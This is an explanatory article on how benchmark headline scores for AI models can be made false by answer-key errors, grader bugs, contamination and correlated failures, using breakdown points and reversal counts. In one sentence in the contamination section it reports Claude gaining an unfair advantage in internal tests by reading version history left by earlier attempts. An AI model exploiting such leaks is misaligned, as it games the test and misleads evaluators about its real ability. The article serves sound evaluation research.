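# Breakdown of Aggregate AI Safety and Capability Scores under Correlated Failures

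## How a headline score is made and how it can be wrong

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models to compare them. It may produce hundreds of results for each model, but people usually quote only a single percentage or a place in a ranking. Some of the results are usually wrong, for example because the answer key contains a mistake or the marking software rejects a good answer. Whether a few such errors make the headline figure false depends on the rule that combines the results, and on whether the errors are scattered or come from one shared fault. Statisticians face the same problem with any estimate from imperfect data. They measure an estimate's resistance to errors by its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can move it arbitrarily far or to the edge of its range.

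### From one item to a leaderboard

SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, is a convenient example because several organisations have described in detail how it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company decided to stop reporting scores on it.

The benchmark has 500 items. An *item* is one test question, task or prompt, with one recorded result for each model and attempt. These items come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each pairs the text of an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) with the project's code from before the fix. In one item, the login function in Django, a framework for building websites, queries the database even when it has received no username. The model has to change Django's code to stop this.

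The *harness* is the software that runs the model on the items and records the results. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the harness that the group uses for its own tests. For each item, the harness opens a container, a sealed-off Linux workspace, with the project's code inside. It blocks network access and deletes the part of the project's version history that came after the issue, because that part contains the human programmers' fix. It then sends the model the issue text, runs the commands the model writes and returns the output, repeating the last two steps until the model finishes or uses up its allowance of text. Choices at this stage can change scores, so the benchmark's own website, SWE-bench, offers a comparison in which every model works inside the same minimal program. Even there, results from versions 1 and 2 of the program are not necessarily comparable.

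A *grader* is whatever decides whether a result passes. It may be a suite of tests, a parser that extracts an answer and compares it with a key, or another language model, called a judge. SWE-bench Verified uses two groups of tests that the model doesn't see. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the model has fixed the problem. The second group contains regression tests, which passed before the change and must still pass, to check that it broke nothing else. The model passes the item only if every test passes, so one faulty test can fail a correct repair.

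The last step is the *aggregate*, the rule that turns item results into a headline score or ranking. On the SWE-bench leaderboard it is the percentage of items resolved, so the Django item adds either 0.2 percentage points to a model's score or nothing. The score does not show the details of the run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the European Union and the United States, published guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance treats summary statistics as insufficient on their own, advises evaluators to keep full logs, and warns that bugs and misconfigurations do not always show in aggregate figures.

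### The table of results

Before aggregation, the results can be laid out as a table with one row for each model and one column for each item. Each cell holds a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a failure, or several such marks if the model made several attempts. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run already produces this data and argues that evaluators should publish it. If they publish only the aggregate, outsiders cannot tell which items a model's lead depends on.

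The simplest aggregate is the mean of a row, which is the share of items the model passes. If the model attempts each item more than once, the score can be *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, or *pass^k*, the probability that all k succeed. Both are averaged over items. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a model that succeeds on 75% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%, and its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

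Some aggregates are rankings rather than percentages. A leaderboard may rank models on each of many tasks and then combine the ranks, or it may compute a ranking from votes in which a person or a judge model picks the better of two answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to choose an aggregation rule that fits their purpose, such as mean accuracy for typical performance or worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

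### Random error and corruption

Even a faultless test gives a somewhat accidental score, because other items of the same kind would have given a different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool and measures this *random error* by the standard error of the mean. For items with a pass or a fail it is

√(s(1 − s)/n),

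where s is the share of items passed and n the number of items. A model that passes 76% of 500 items has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. Four times as many items would halve it.

How much of this error matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Error from which questions happened to be sampled affects only the estimate for the wider population. The estimate for the fixed items still has some error because a model's answers vary between attempts, but more attempts reduce it.

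Corruption behaves differently. A *corrupted item* is one whose recorded result does not reflect what its makers meant it to measure. Its effect on the mean is a matter of arithmetic:

recorded score = score without faults + (false passes − false failures)/n.

If faults cause false failures on 5% of the items, the score is five points too low. Increasing the benchmark from 500 items to 50,000 doesn't reduce this error if the new items come from the same process and have faults at the same rate. It does shrink the standard error tenfold, so the larger benchmark gives an equally wrong score with a narrower error bar. False passes and false failures can cancel in the mean, but we can rely on this only if there is some reason to expect equal numbers of them.

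Using language models as judges raises the same difficulty. A judge may favour the answers of particular models, and this bias carries over from item to item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) isolates the part of the error that comes from the pairing of a system with a judge, which can be reduced only by adding judges, not items. In the simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), nominal 95% confidence intervals contain the true value less often as the number of items grows, because the intervals narrow while the variation due to the choice of prompt and judge stays the same.

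### Where corrupted items come from

The simplest way a headline score can be wrong is through an error in the answer key. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions by experts, includes a physics problem about the apparent angles between four distant stars. The answer is a ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative, but the key gave −√2. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a mistake in the final arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol gave the correct answer, 2 − √2, and the benchmark marked it wrong. Later benchmarks can also copy such errors from older datasets, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some wrong labels to this kind of copying.

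A bug in the grader can make a score wrong even when the answer key is right. One problem in PHYBench, another set of physics problems, is to find the tension in a rope that ties three balls together while a fourth rests on top. The key gives √6P/18, where P is the weight of a ball. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity. The grader scores an answer by how far its written form is from the key's, and it gave this one zero.

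Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine 250 rejected answers from four benchmarks, and in 238 cases the item or the grader was at fault. This share can't be used to estimate how often benchmarks err in general, because the audit covered only rejected answers, and on two of the benchmarks only items that the model had failed on every attempt. Faulty items are concentrated in such samples. The audit also could not detect wrong answers that a grader had accepted.

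*Contamination* is a model's access to the answers, either in training or during the test. The projects behind SWE-bench Verified are public, and many developers train models on public code. The tests for one Django item require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue text does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the item anyway. In its written reasoning, it named the parameter and made a fair guess at the version of Django that introduced it. OpenAI connects this knowledge with the project's release notes. The code passed the tests, so the recorded result is accurate in a narrow sense, but the model relied partly on memory, and the item was meant to measure programming. Leaks during a test have a similar effect. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

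Broken test environments can also distort a score. When Anthropic set up Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces these errors to a setting that killed a container the moment it exceeded its allotted resources. Raising the limit to three times the specification cut the errors from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. With no limit, the score was six points higher than under the strict setting, partly because the model could use more resource-intensive methods, which changes what the test measures.

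A tight memory limit also affects some models more than others. On one task, some models first install many data-analysis packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others do the math with Python's standard library and never reach the limit.

A faulty item does not always change a model's score, because a model that fails it might also have failed a sound version. Even so, the published estimates of faults in SWE-bench Verified are large compared with the few points that often separate the top models on a leaderboard. Epoch AI has estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI audited 138 items that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material problems in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 items, or 16% of the benchmark, without counting any faults among the 362 items outside the audit.

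### Two models and 500 items

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items in 20 clusters of 25. A *cluster* is a group of items that can fail together because they share a source, template, grader or environment. Model A passes 380 items and model B passes 370. In one cluster, A passes 22 items and B passes 10.

| | One cluster (25 items) | The other 19 clusters (475 items) | All 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
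| Model A | 22 | 358 | 380 (76%) |
| Model B | 10 | 360 | 370 (74%) |

A's headline score is two points higher than B's. Random error alone makes this lead weak evidence about how the models compare on similar items in general. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item, which lowers the standard error to the extent that the models tend to fail the same items. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, it would be 1.9 points, still about as large as the lead. The claim that A beats B on these 500 items, though, involves no sampling error and is true if the table is right.

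The table may be wrong. B is two items ahead across the other 19 clusters, so A's lead comes entirely from one cluster of 25 items out of 500. A may be better at the kind of task in that cluster, its training data may have included the answers, or B's containers may have kept running out of memory. Any of these could produce the same 22 and 10 in the table and the same 76% and 74% on the leaderboard, so someone would have to read the transcripts or rerun the cluster to tell which happened.

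"A beats B" is a ranking claim, and it depends only on the difference between two rows. A threshold claim, such as "unsafe responses stay below 1%", compares one row with a fixed value. The same fault can leave a ranking correct but make a threshold claim wrong. If a grader bug failed both models on 20 items that both should have passed, A would drop to 72% and B to 70%. A would still lead by two points, but anyone who required a score of at least 75% would reject A by mistake.

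In safety tests, missing one unsafe response can make the reported claim false. With 500 harmful requests, a rate "below 1%" allows at most four unsafe responses. If the grader records four and misses a fifth, the reported rate is 0.8%, but the true rate is 1% and therefore not below it.

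## The breakdown point and its version for bounded scores

The breakdown point comes from robust statistics, which deals with data containing gross errors. It works well for measurements such as times or lengths, where one slip can turn 7 into 7,000. An error in a pass/fail result does less damage, since it can at most turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. For judging a claim that model A beats model B, counting how many results would have to change before B came out ahead is more useful.

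### The classical definition

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), he recalls that he already had a method for approximating the effect of small errors on an estimate, and wanted a simple measure of how large the errors could get before the approximation became useless. He acknowledges the influence of J. L. Hodges, who had published a narrower idea, the "tolerance of extreme values", in 1967. Hampel's definition applied in the limit of very large samples. In 1983 David Donoho and Peter Huber set out a simpler version for finite samples, which suits a benchmark with a fixed number of items.

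Take a sample X of n observations and an estimate T(X). Someone may replace any m of the observations with any values at all, which gives a new sample X′. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction m/n for which the estimate can move without limit:

ε* = min { m/n : sup |T(X′) − T(X)| = ∞ },

where sup, roughly the largest possible value, runs over all the samples X′ that someone could make by replacing m observations.

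Suppose a model takes 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 minutes on five tasks. The mean is 5 minutes. If a clock fault turns the 7 into 7,000, the mean rises to 1,403.6. Adding c to one of n observations moves the mean by c/n, and c can be as large as we like, so one bad observation can move the mean by any amount. The breakdown point of the mean is therefore 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The median of the five times is 5 minutes before and after the fault. It is the third smallest value, so it can become huge only if at least three of the five values are huge. The median stays within the range of the untouched observations as long as they are the majority. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give its breakdown point as ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is 3/5 for five observations and 1/2 for 500.

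In large samples, an estimate of a typical value that shifts along with the data, as the mean and median do, cannot have a breakdown point above one half. Suppose we replace half of the observations with a copy of the other half, moved a million units to the right. Nothing in the data now distinguishes the originals from the copies, so the estimate must be far from at least one of the groups.

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It drops the g smallest and the g largest observations and averages the rest. With g = 1, the five running times give (4 + 5 + 6)/3 = 5 minutes, with or without the clock fault. If g + 1 values go wrong in the same direction, one of them remains after trimming, so the breakdown point is (g + 1)/n. For 500 observations trimmed by 10% at each end, g is 50 and the breakdown point is 51/500, or just over 10%.

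### Scores between 0 and 1

A pass rate is the mean of items scored 0 or 1, so corrupting a fraction e of the items moves it by at most e, whereas a single corrupted observation can move the mean of unbounded data arbitrarily far. Because a pass rate stays bounded however many items are corrupted, the classical definition gives it no breakdown point.

One repair is to count reaching the edge of the range as breakdown. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, show that this is mathematically possible, because one can redefine distance so that the edge values are infinitely far away. They leave open whether such a definition is sensible in any particular case. It isn't much use for pass rates. In the 500-item example, model A passes 380 items, so it reaches 100% after 120 changes and 0% after 380. The smaller number sets its breakdown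 point, which would be 120/500, or 24%. A model that passes 490 items would have a breakdown point of 2%, so the better model looks more fragile because it is closer to the ceiling. Neither breakdown point helps decide whether A beats B.

A bounded score also does not collapse at any single moment. Davies and Gather demonstrated this with a rank correlation, a measure of association that lies between −1 and 1. They took a sample of 20 points and moved one point at a time. The correlation rose from −0.33 to 0.28 after three moves, to 0.88 after nine and to 1 after fourteen, and each value was reasonable for the data at that stage. By contrast, when they tried to push the median of 20 ordinary measurements up to 100, it stayed near zero through nine moves and jumped to about 100 on the tenth. A pass rate behaves like the correlation because every changed item has the same small effect.

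Xuming He (2005), in another *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, warns against taking the formal definition too literally. An estimate capped at some large value never breaks down by that definition, even though the cap has not improved it. He prefers an intuitive version, in which the breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that could make an estimate or a test useless. What counts as useless depends on the purpose. If a score is meant to support a claim, the relevant amount of bad data is the amount that makes the claim false.

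### The reversal count

Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, replace the infinite distance in the classical definition with a fixed one. Their threshold breakdown point is the smallest fraction of observations that someone must change to move an estimate by a given amount. They also consider the largest shift that m changed observations can cause. Changing m of n items can move a pass rate by at most m/n, so a shift of two percentage points on 500 items requires changing 10 of them.

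With benchmarks, the claim itself determines how far the score has to move. The *reversal count* is the smallest number of items whose results must change to reverse a stated claim. For a threshold claim we get it by subtraction. If the claim requires at least T passes and the model has P, the count is

P − T + 1.

A requirement of 75% on 500 items means 375 passes. Model A has 380, so the claim that A meets the requirement has a reversal count of 6. Model B has 370, and the claim that B falls short has a count of 5.

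The reversal count for a limit on failures works the same way. It is U − r, where U is the smallest number of unsafe responses that would break the limit and r is the number the grader recorded. For a limit of "below 1%" on 500 harmful requests, U is 5, so the reversal count is 1 if the grader recorded four unsafe responses and 5 if it recorded none. A claim that failures are rare therefore has a small reversal count however well the model does, because the count cannot exceed U.

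For a ranking claim, the count depends on the lead d, measured in items, and on the kind of change we allow. If A leads B by 10 items, d = 10.

| Change to one item | Effect on the lead | Items needed to tie | Items needed to reverse | For a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model's result flips | 1 | d | d + 1 | 10 and 11 |
| Both models' results flip | 2 | d/2, rounded up | d/2, rounded down, plus 1 | 5 and 6 |
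| Deletion of an item that A passes and B fails | 1 | d | d + 1 | 10 and 11 |

Contamination could cause a flip in one model's results. If A passed 10 items only because the answers were in its training data, both models would have 370 passes without the leak. With 11 such items, A would fall to 369 and B would lead.

An error in the answer key can make both models' results on an item wrong. If A gives the same wrong answer as the key and B gives the right one, the grader passes A and fails B. Correcting the key then takes a pass from A and gives one to B. Five such corrections bring both models to 375, and a sixth puts B ahead by 376 to 374. There are always enough items for this, because a model that leads by d must pass at least d items that its rival fails.

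Deletion matters because benchmark maintainers often withdraw faulty items instead of repairing them. If they delete 10 items that A passes and B fails, both models have 370 passes out of 490. Deleting an eleventh such item puts B ahead, with 370 passes out of 489 to A's 369. Because A starts with a lead of 10, an eleventh exists only if B passes at least one item that A fails. In the example, B passes at least two such items, because it is two items ahead outside A's best cluster. Deleting items that both models pass, or both fail, changes the scores but not their order.

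So A's lead has a reversal count of 6 (1.2% of the items) if one fault can affect both models, and 11 (2.2%) if it can't. For comparison, Epoch AI's error estimate for SWE-bench Verified corresponds to 25–50 faulty items.

The wording of the claim also matters. "A leads by at least two points" becomes false after a single change, because A leads by exactly two points. "A is the best of twelve models" is only as secure as A's lead over its closest rival. Where one fault can spoil a whole cluster of items, counting clusters may make more sense than counting items.

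### Robust averages on pass/fail items

On 500 ordinary measurements, the median withstands 249 bad values and the mean withstands none. On pass/fail items, however, the median barely distinguishes models. A has 120 zeros and 380 ones, so its median is 1, as it is for B and every other model that passes more than half the items. A model that passes less than half has a median of 0, and one that passes exactly half has a median of ½ by the usual convention. A leaderboard of medians would therefore tie a model that passes 51% of items with one that passes 99%.

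The median isn't robust when the pass rate is near 50%. A model with 251 passes out of 500 has a median of 1, and changing two of those passes to failures lowers it to 0.

Repeated values cause similar problems for other robust measures. Davies and Gather give an example with the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that takes the median distance of the observations from their own median. If 11 observations are all different, the measure breaks down only when five of them are corrupted. In their example, five of the 11 observations equal 1.3, so changing one more value to 1.3 gives that value a majority and brings the measure to zero, which counts as breakdown for a measure of spread. Pass/fail results take only two values, so their median absolute deviation is zero for any model that passes or fails more than half the items.

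The trimmed mean at least separates A from B. Let p be the share of items a model passes, and trim a share a of the items at each end. The bottom of the sorted list consists of failures and the top consists of passes, so trimming removes a share a of each. What remains is a share 1 − 2a of the items, of which p − a are passes:

trimmed mean = (p − a)/(1 − 2a), for p between a and 1 − a.

With 10% trimming, A scores 330/400, or 82.5%, and B scores 320/400, or 80%, so the gap grows from 2 points to 2.5. Each changed item now moves the score by 1/400 instead of 1/500, which makes the trimmed average more sensitive to a single item than the plain one, even though it is meant to be robust. The formula only stretches the scale, so the order of the models stays the same. A still ties with B after 10 changes to one model's results and falls behind after 11. Outside the formula's range, trimming removes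 the differences between models, and every model that passes more than 90% of the items gets a perfect score.

Robust methods reduce the influence of values far from the rest, but a false pass is a 1 among hundreds of other 1s, so it does not stand out. A textbook section titled *Robust estimators* describes a simple rule that flags observations more than three standard deviations from the mean. For pass/fail results with pass rate p, a failure lies √(p/(1 − p)) standard deviations below the mean. For A this is 1.8, so the rule flags nothing. Once a model passes more than 90% of the items, the distance exceeds three and the rule flags every failure, whether or not the grader was right about it. Applying the rule to a safety test with a high pass rate would therefore discard the failures, which are the results that matter.

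### Subsets of unequal size

Many benchmarks consist of subsets, such as school subjects, and some report the average of the subset scores so that a large subject does not dominate. This gives the items unequal weights. With K subsets, an item in a subset of size n_j moves the headline score by 1/(K × n_j), compared with 1/n in a plain mean over all n items. An item therefore has more weight than it would in a plain mean whenever its subset is smaller than average.

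Suppose 500 items form one subset of 20 and four subsets of 120. An item in the small subset moves the equally weighted score by one percentage point, five times as much as in the plain mean. An item in a large subset moves it by 0.17 points. If A leads B by two points on the equally weighted score, changing A's results on two items in the small subset can erase the lead, and changing a third can reverse it. A single wrong answer key in that subset can reduce A's lead by two points. To find the reversal count, we have to start with the most heavily weighted items on which the lead can shrink and work down until it is gone.

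Leads at the top of real leaderboards can be much smaller than two points. *Position* (Oh, 2026) gives the example of the evaluation framework HELM's leaderboard for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In January 2025, first and second place were 0.0007 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subject with 100 questions, one question moves the mean of the 57 subject scores by 1/5,700, or about 0.00018, so changing one model's answers to about four such questions would close the gap. Oh instead measures stability by the share of whole subjects or datasets whose removal reverses a ranking.

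### Reversing statistical significance

Researchers often claim that one model's lead over another is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a lead so large. That claim can fail long before the ranking does.

In medicine, Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014) propose a measure for this in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*. Their *fragility index* is the smallest number of patients whose outcome must change for a significant result to lose its significance. They take the group with fewer events, such as heart attacks, change one patient's outcome from no event to an event, and recalculate the P value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large if the treatment had no effect. They repeat this until the P value reaches 0.05. *Fragility measures for typical cases* traces the idea to Feinstein,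 who measured how far an estimate moves when two outcomes change, and to Walter, who connected this to significance.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the index with two imaginary trials. In the first, one of 100 patients on a drug has a heart attack, against nine of 100 on a placebo. In the second, 200 of 4,000 patients on the drug have one, against 250 of 4,000 on the placebo. The P value is 0.02 in both. One more heart attack in the drug group of the small trial raises its P value to 0.06, so that trial has a fragility index of 1. One more in the drug group of the large trial makes no meaningful difference.

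They then calculated the index for 399 real trials from leading medical journals. The median was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. One of their examples is a trial of intravenous magnesium after suspected heart attacks. It had 2,316 patients and found 24% lower mortality, with a fragility index of 1. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit.

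We can do the same calculation for a benchmark. Suppose that out of 500 items, model C passes 100 that model D fails, and D passes 70 that C fails. C leads by 30 items, or six percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired pass/fail results, uses only the items on which the models differ and divides the lead by the square root of their number. The result is 30/√170 = 2.30, which is significant at the 5% level because it is above 1.96. If five of the items that only C passed turn out to be failures, the result falls to 25/√165 = 1.95 and the lead is no longer significant. For D to take the lead, 31 of C's passes would have to become failures.

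Errors can also make a difference look significant when it isn't. In 1990 Xuming He, Douglas Simpson and Stephen Portnoy defined breakdown for statistical tests by how much contamination it takes to hide a real effect and how much it takes to produce a false one. Their definitions apply to whole populations. In 1996 Zhang defined a version for a particular sample, the smallest share of the observations that can flip the test's decision. This is the reversal count of the claim "the difference is significant", expressed as a fraction of the sample.

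Ke and Avella Medina extend Zhang's approach to a wide class of tests and apply it to a trial of calcium's effect on blood pressure in 21 men. The effect is not significant in the original data. Changing one observation can make it significant at the 5% level, but not at the 0.1% level.

*Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it* finds a strong inverse correlation between the fragility index and the P value, and cites earlier work that called the index a "repackaged" P value. Walsh and colleagues' two imaginary trials show that the index and the P value can diverge when trials differ greatly in size, but the criticism still has merit. It also applies to benchmarks. If only one model's results are changed, the reversal count for two plain pass rates is just the lead in items plus one.

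The count is convenient because a reader can compare it directly with the number of patients, or items, whose results are in doubt. Walsh and colleagues did this with patients who had dropped out and whose outcomes were unknown. Of the 306 trials that clearly reported such losses, 162 had lost more patients than their fragility index.

### Worst cases and likely cases

A reversal count describes the worst case, in which every changed result hurts the leader. Real faults may cancel out, or fall on items that don't affect the ranking. One could object that the count therefore gives no information about how likely a reversal is.

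That is correct, and Xuming He accepts that the breakdown point is conservative by definition, but he sees no harm in this as long as people know what it measures. A conservative count can still confirm A's lead, though it cannot refute it. If auditors can show that at most four of the 500 items are faulty, A is ahead of B whichever items those are, because even five would only produce a tie. If they find 25 faulty items, A may well still be ahead, but someone has to check which results those items affected.

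Scattered faults are much less dangerous than the worst case. Suppose A truly passes 380 items and B passes 370, and the grader wrongly rejects each good solution independently with probability 5%. It rejects 37 or 38 solutions on average, more than three times the 11 that could reverse the ranking if they all fell on A. But these rejections fall on both models almost equally, so A's expected lead shrinks only from 10 items to 9.5, and B comes out ahead in roughly one run in twenty.

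*Three-group variance-ratio tests for heteroscedasticity in linear regression* (2026) describes a test that divides the data into three parts and compares how much each part varies. A simulation in the paper shows the same contrast. Errors in about 8% of the observations can force a false positive if they all fall in the same part. When 10% of the observations were wrong but scattered at random, the false positive rate rose only to 7–11%.

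But in practice, a single decision about the harness can change far more results than a typical reversal count, and it can affect some models more than others. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) ran 12 models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice items in 26 setups, which varied the order of the options, the prompt format and the method of reading the answer. Some setups used the answer in the model's text, while others used the option the model gave the highest probability. One model, gemma4-31b, scored 31% in one setup and 89% in another, a difference of more than 2,000 items.

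Four of the 12 models came first in at least one setup. Two of them took 24 of the 26 first places, with median leads of about 180 and 100 items, so most of these wins were not close. The other two each came first once, with leads of one and three items. None of the setups was faulty, and Parupudi considers them equally defensible, so the changed results are not corrupted items in the strict sense. But an ordinary choice of setup can change the results on hundreds of items, so a lead of three gives little protection.

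A grader fault can affect the two scores just as unequally. If the grader that wrongly rejects 5% of good solutions did so only for A, perhaps because of how A formats its answers, A would lose about 19 passes and finish nine items behind B.

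## Failures that share a cause

A grader fault can change dozens of results at once, but groups of failures can also have other causes. Researchers use the phrase "correlated failure" for three situations.

One fault may corrupt the results of many items at once. If the container for a project lacks a library that the tests need, every item from that project fails, even if the model's code is correct.

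A model may fail many related items because it lacks a skill they all require. For example, a model that misunderstands how Django builds database queries will fail most tasks that involve them. The benchmark scores these failures correctly, but we learn less about the model's general ability from twenty of them than from twenty failures on unrelated tasks.

Several models may fail the same items because the items are hard, because the models learned the same mistake from similar training text, or because the answer key is wrong.

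Related failures by one model lie along a row of the results table, and failures that several models share lie down a column. Both patterns can occur with or without a fault, so someone has to examine the items to find out whether the results are wrong.

### Common and differential faults

Suppose a fault changes A's number of passes by c_A and B's by c_B. Then

lead with the fault = lead without it + c_A − c_B.

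A *common fault* changes every model's result in the same way, so c_A equals c_B and the lead stays the same even though the scores change. The grader bug that failed A and B on 20 items that both should have passed was a common fault. A *differential fault* affects some models more than others, as when a grader rejects 5% of good solutions from A alone. It reverses the order if the leader loses more passes than its rival and the difference is larger than the lead.

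A fault that affects every model is not necessarily common. In the 500-item example, A passes 22 items in one cluster and B passes 10. If the containers for that cluster crash for everyone, both models score zero there. A's total falls from 380 to 358 and B's from 370 to 360, so B takes the lead. To classify a fault, we therefore have to compare how many results it changed for each model.

### Models that fail on the same items

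In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face (349 models on 12,032 questions) and HELM (71 models on 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

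When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

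Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so models' wrong answers should match more often than random choice would predict. A mistake in the answer key would also raise the agreement, especially between accurate models, because two models that both gave the right answer would appear to have made the same error.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) use a stricter baseline. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmark families, five times each. For every pair of models, they used the wrong answers that the other 36 gave to the same questions to estimate how often the pair would agree by chance. A tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key therefore raises the baseline as well as the pair's observed agreement.

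They then tested whether models that write alike share more errors. They counted two models as writing alike if a file compressor shrank their answers to the same chat prompt much better together than separately. After adjustments for text length, meaning and accuracy, pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmark families. The average correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it shrank to between −0.13 and −0.11 with better measures of meaning. The effect is modest, but difficult or faulty questions cannot easily explain it, so some of the shared errors seem to come from similarities between the models.

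Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured each answer's error against the answer key in powers of ten and averaged the errors over about 350 answers per model and question. A model's answers to the same question had nearly the same error, so 30 of them were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent answers.

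Different models also made similar errors, all tending to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After removing this tendency, the average errors of pairs of models still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 across questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the items as possible errors in the answer key, but removing these items changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Errors in the answer key therefore do not explain most of the shared error on this test. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran without extended reasoning, so the correlation may be different for today's strongest models.

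Items that every model fails are still a good place to look for faults. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 items that none of the top five submissions had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid, compared with their estimate of 5–10% for the whole benchmark. Because all five submissions fail these items, the items cannot put any of them ahead of the others, although repaired versions might.

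Shared failures also reduce the random error of an item-by-item comparison between two models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculated how many items a test would need to detect the score gaps between 40 pairs of models on an earlier Hugging Face leaderboard. Treating the two scores as independent typically required 2.15 times as many items as comparing the models item by item.

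The same overlap is a problem when people use several models as independent checks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines this problem in panels of model judges.

### Items that favour some models

Some items favour particular models even though the items themselves are not flawed. Researchers in educational testing use the term *differential item functioning* when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of passing an item. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) applied the idea to model families such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma.

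The researchers divided the models into two equal groups, keeping each developer's models together. Using the first group, they selected the half of the benchmark's items on which equally able model families differed least, and weighted these items to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty. They then scored the second group on these items, and repeated the process with the groups swapped. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random subsets of items with the same size and mix.

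The overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5–4.2% of all pairs from different families switched places. Pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other switched far more often:

| Benchmark | Close pairs reversed on the selected items | Close pairs reversed on random subsets (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
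| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Even on WinoGrande, where the selected items were no worse than a random subset, about a third of the close pairs changed order. An item may favour a family because it resembles that family's training data, because the grader suits that family's style, or because the family really is better at what the item tests, so the reversals do not prove that the original order was wrong. But on all five benchmarks, a lead of less than one point depended heavily on which items were included. No family gained consistently from the change of items.

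### How much information a cluster carries

When one model fails related items, its score is not biased, but it is less certain than the number of items suggests. Suppose a cluster has m items, each result has variance v, and any two results in the cluster have correlation r. The variance of the number of passes in the cluster is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)r].

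Independent results would have a variance of mv. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, a term from survey statistics. If all clusters have the same size and are independent of one another, the variance of the whole score grows by the same factor. The n items then carry only as much information about the wider population of items as

n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones.

For clusters of 25 items and a within-cluster correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8. The 500 items in the example give about as much information as 86 independent items. The standard error of A's score grows by a factor of √5.8, from 1.9 to 4.6 points, and the 95% interval around the score of 76% runs from 67% to 85%.

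Adding items to existing clusters hardly helps, so the makers of a benchmark need new clusters to learn more. With r = 0.2, a cluster of any size gives no more information than 1/r = 5 independent items, so 20 clusters give no more than 100 independent items would.

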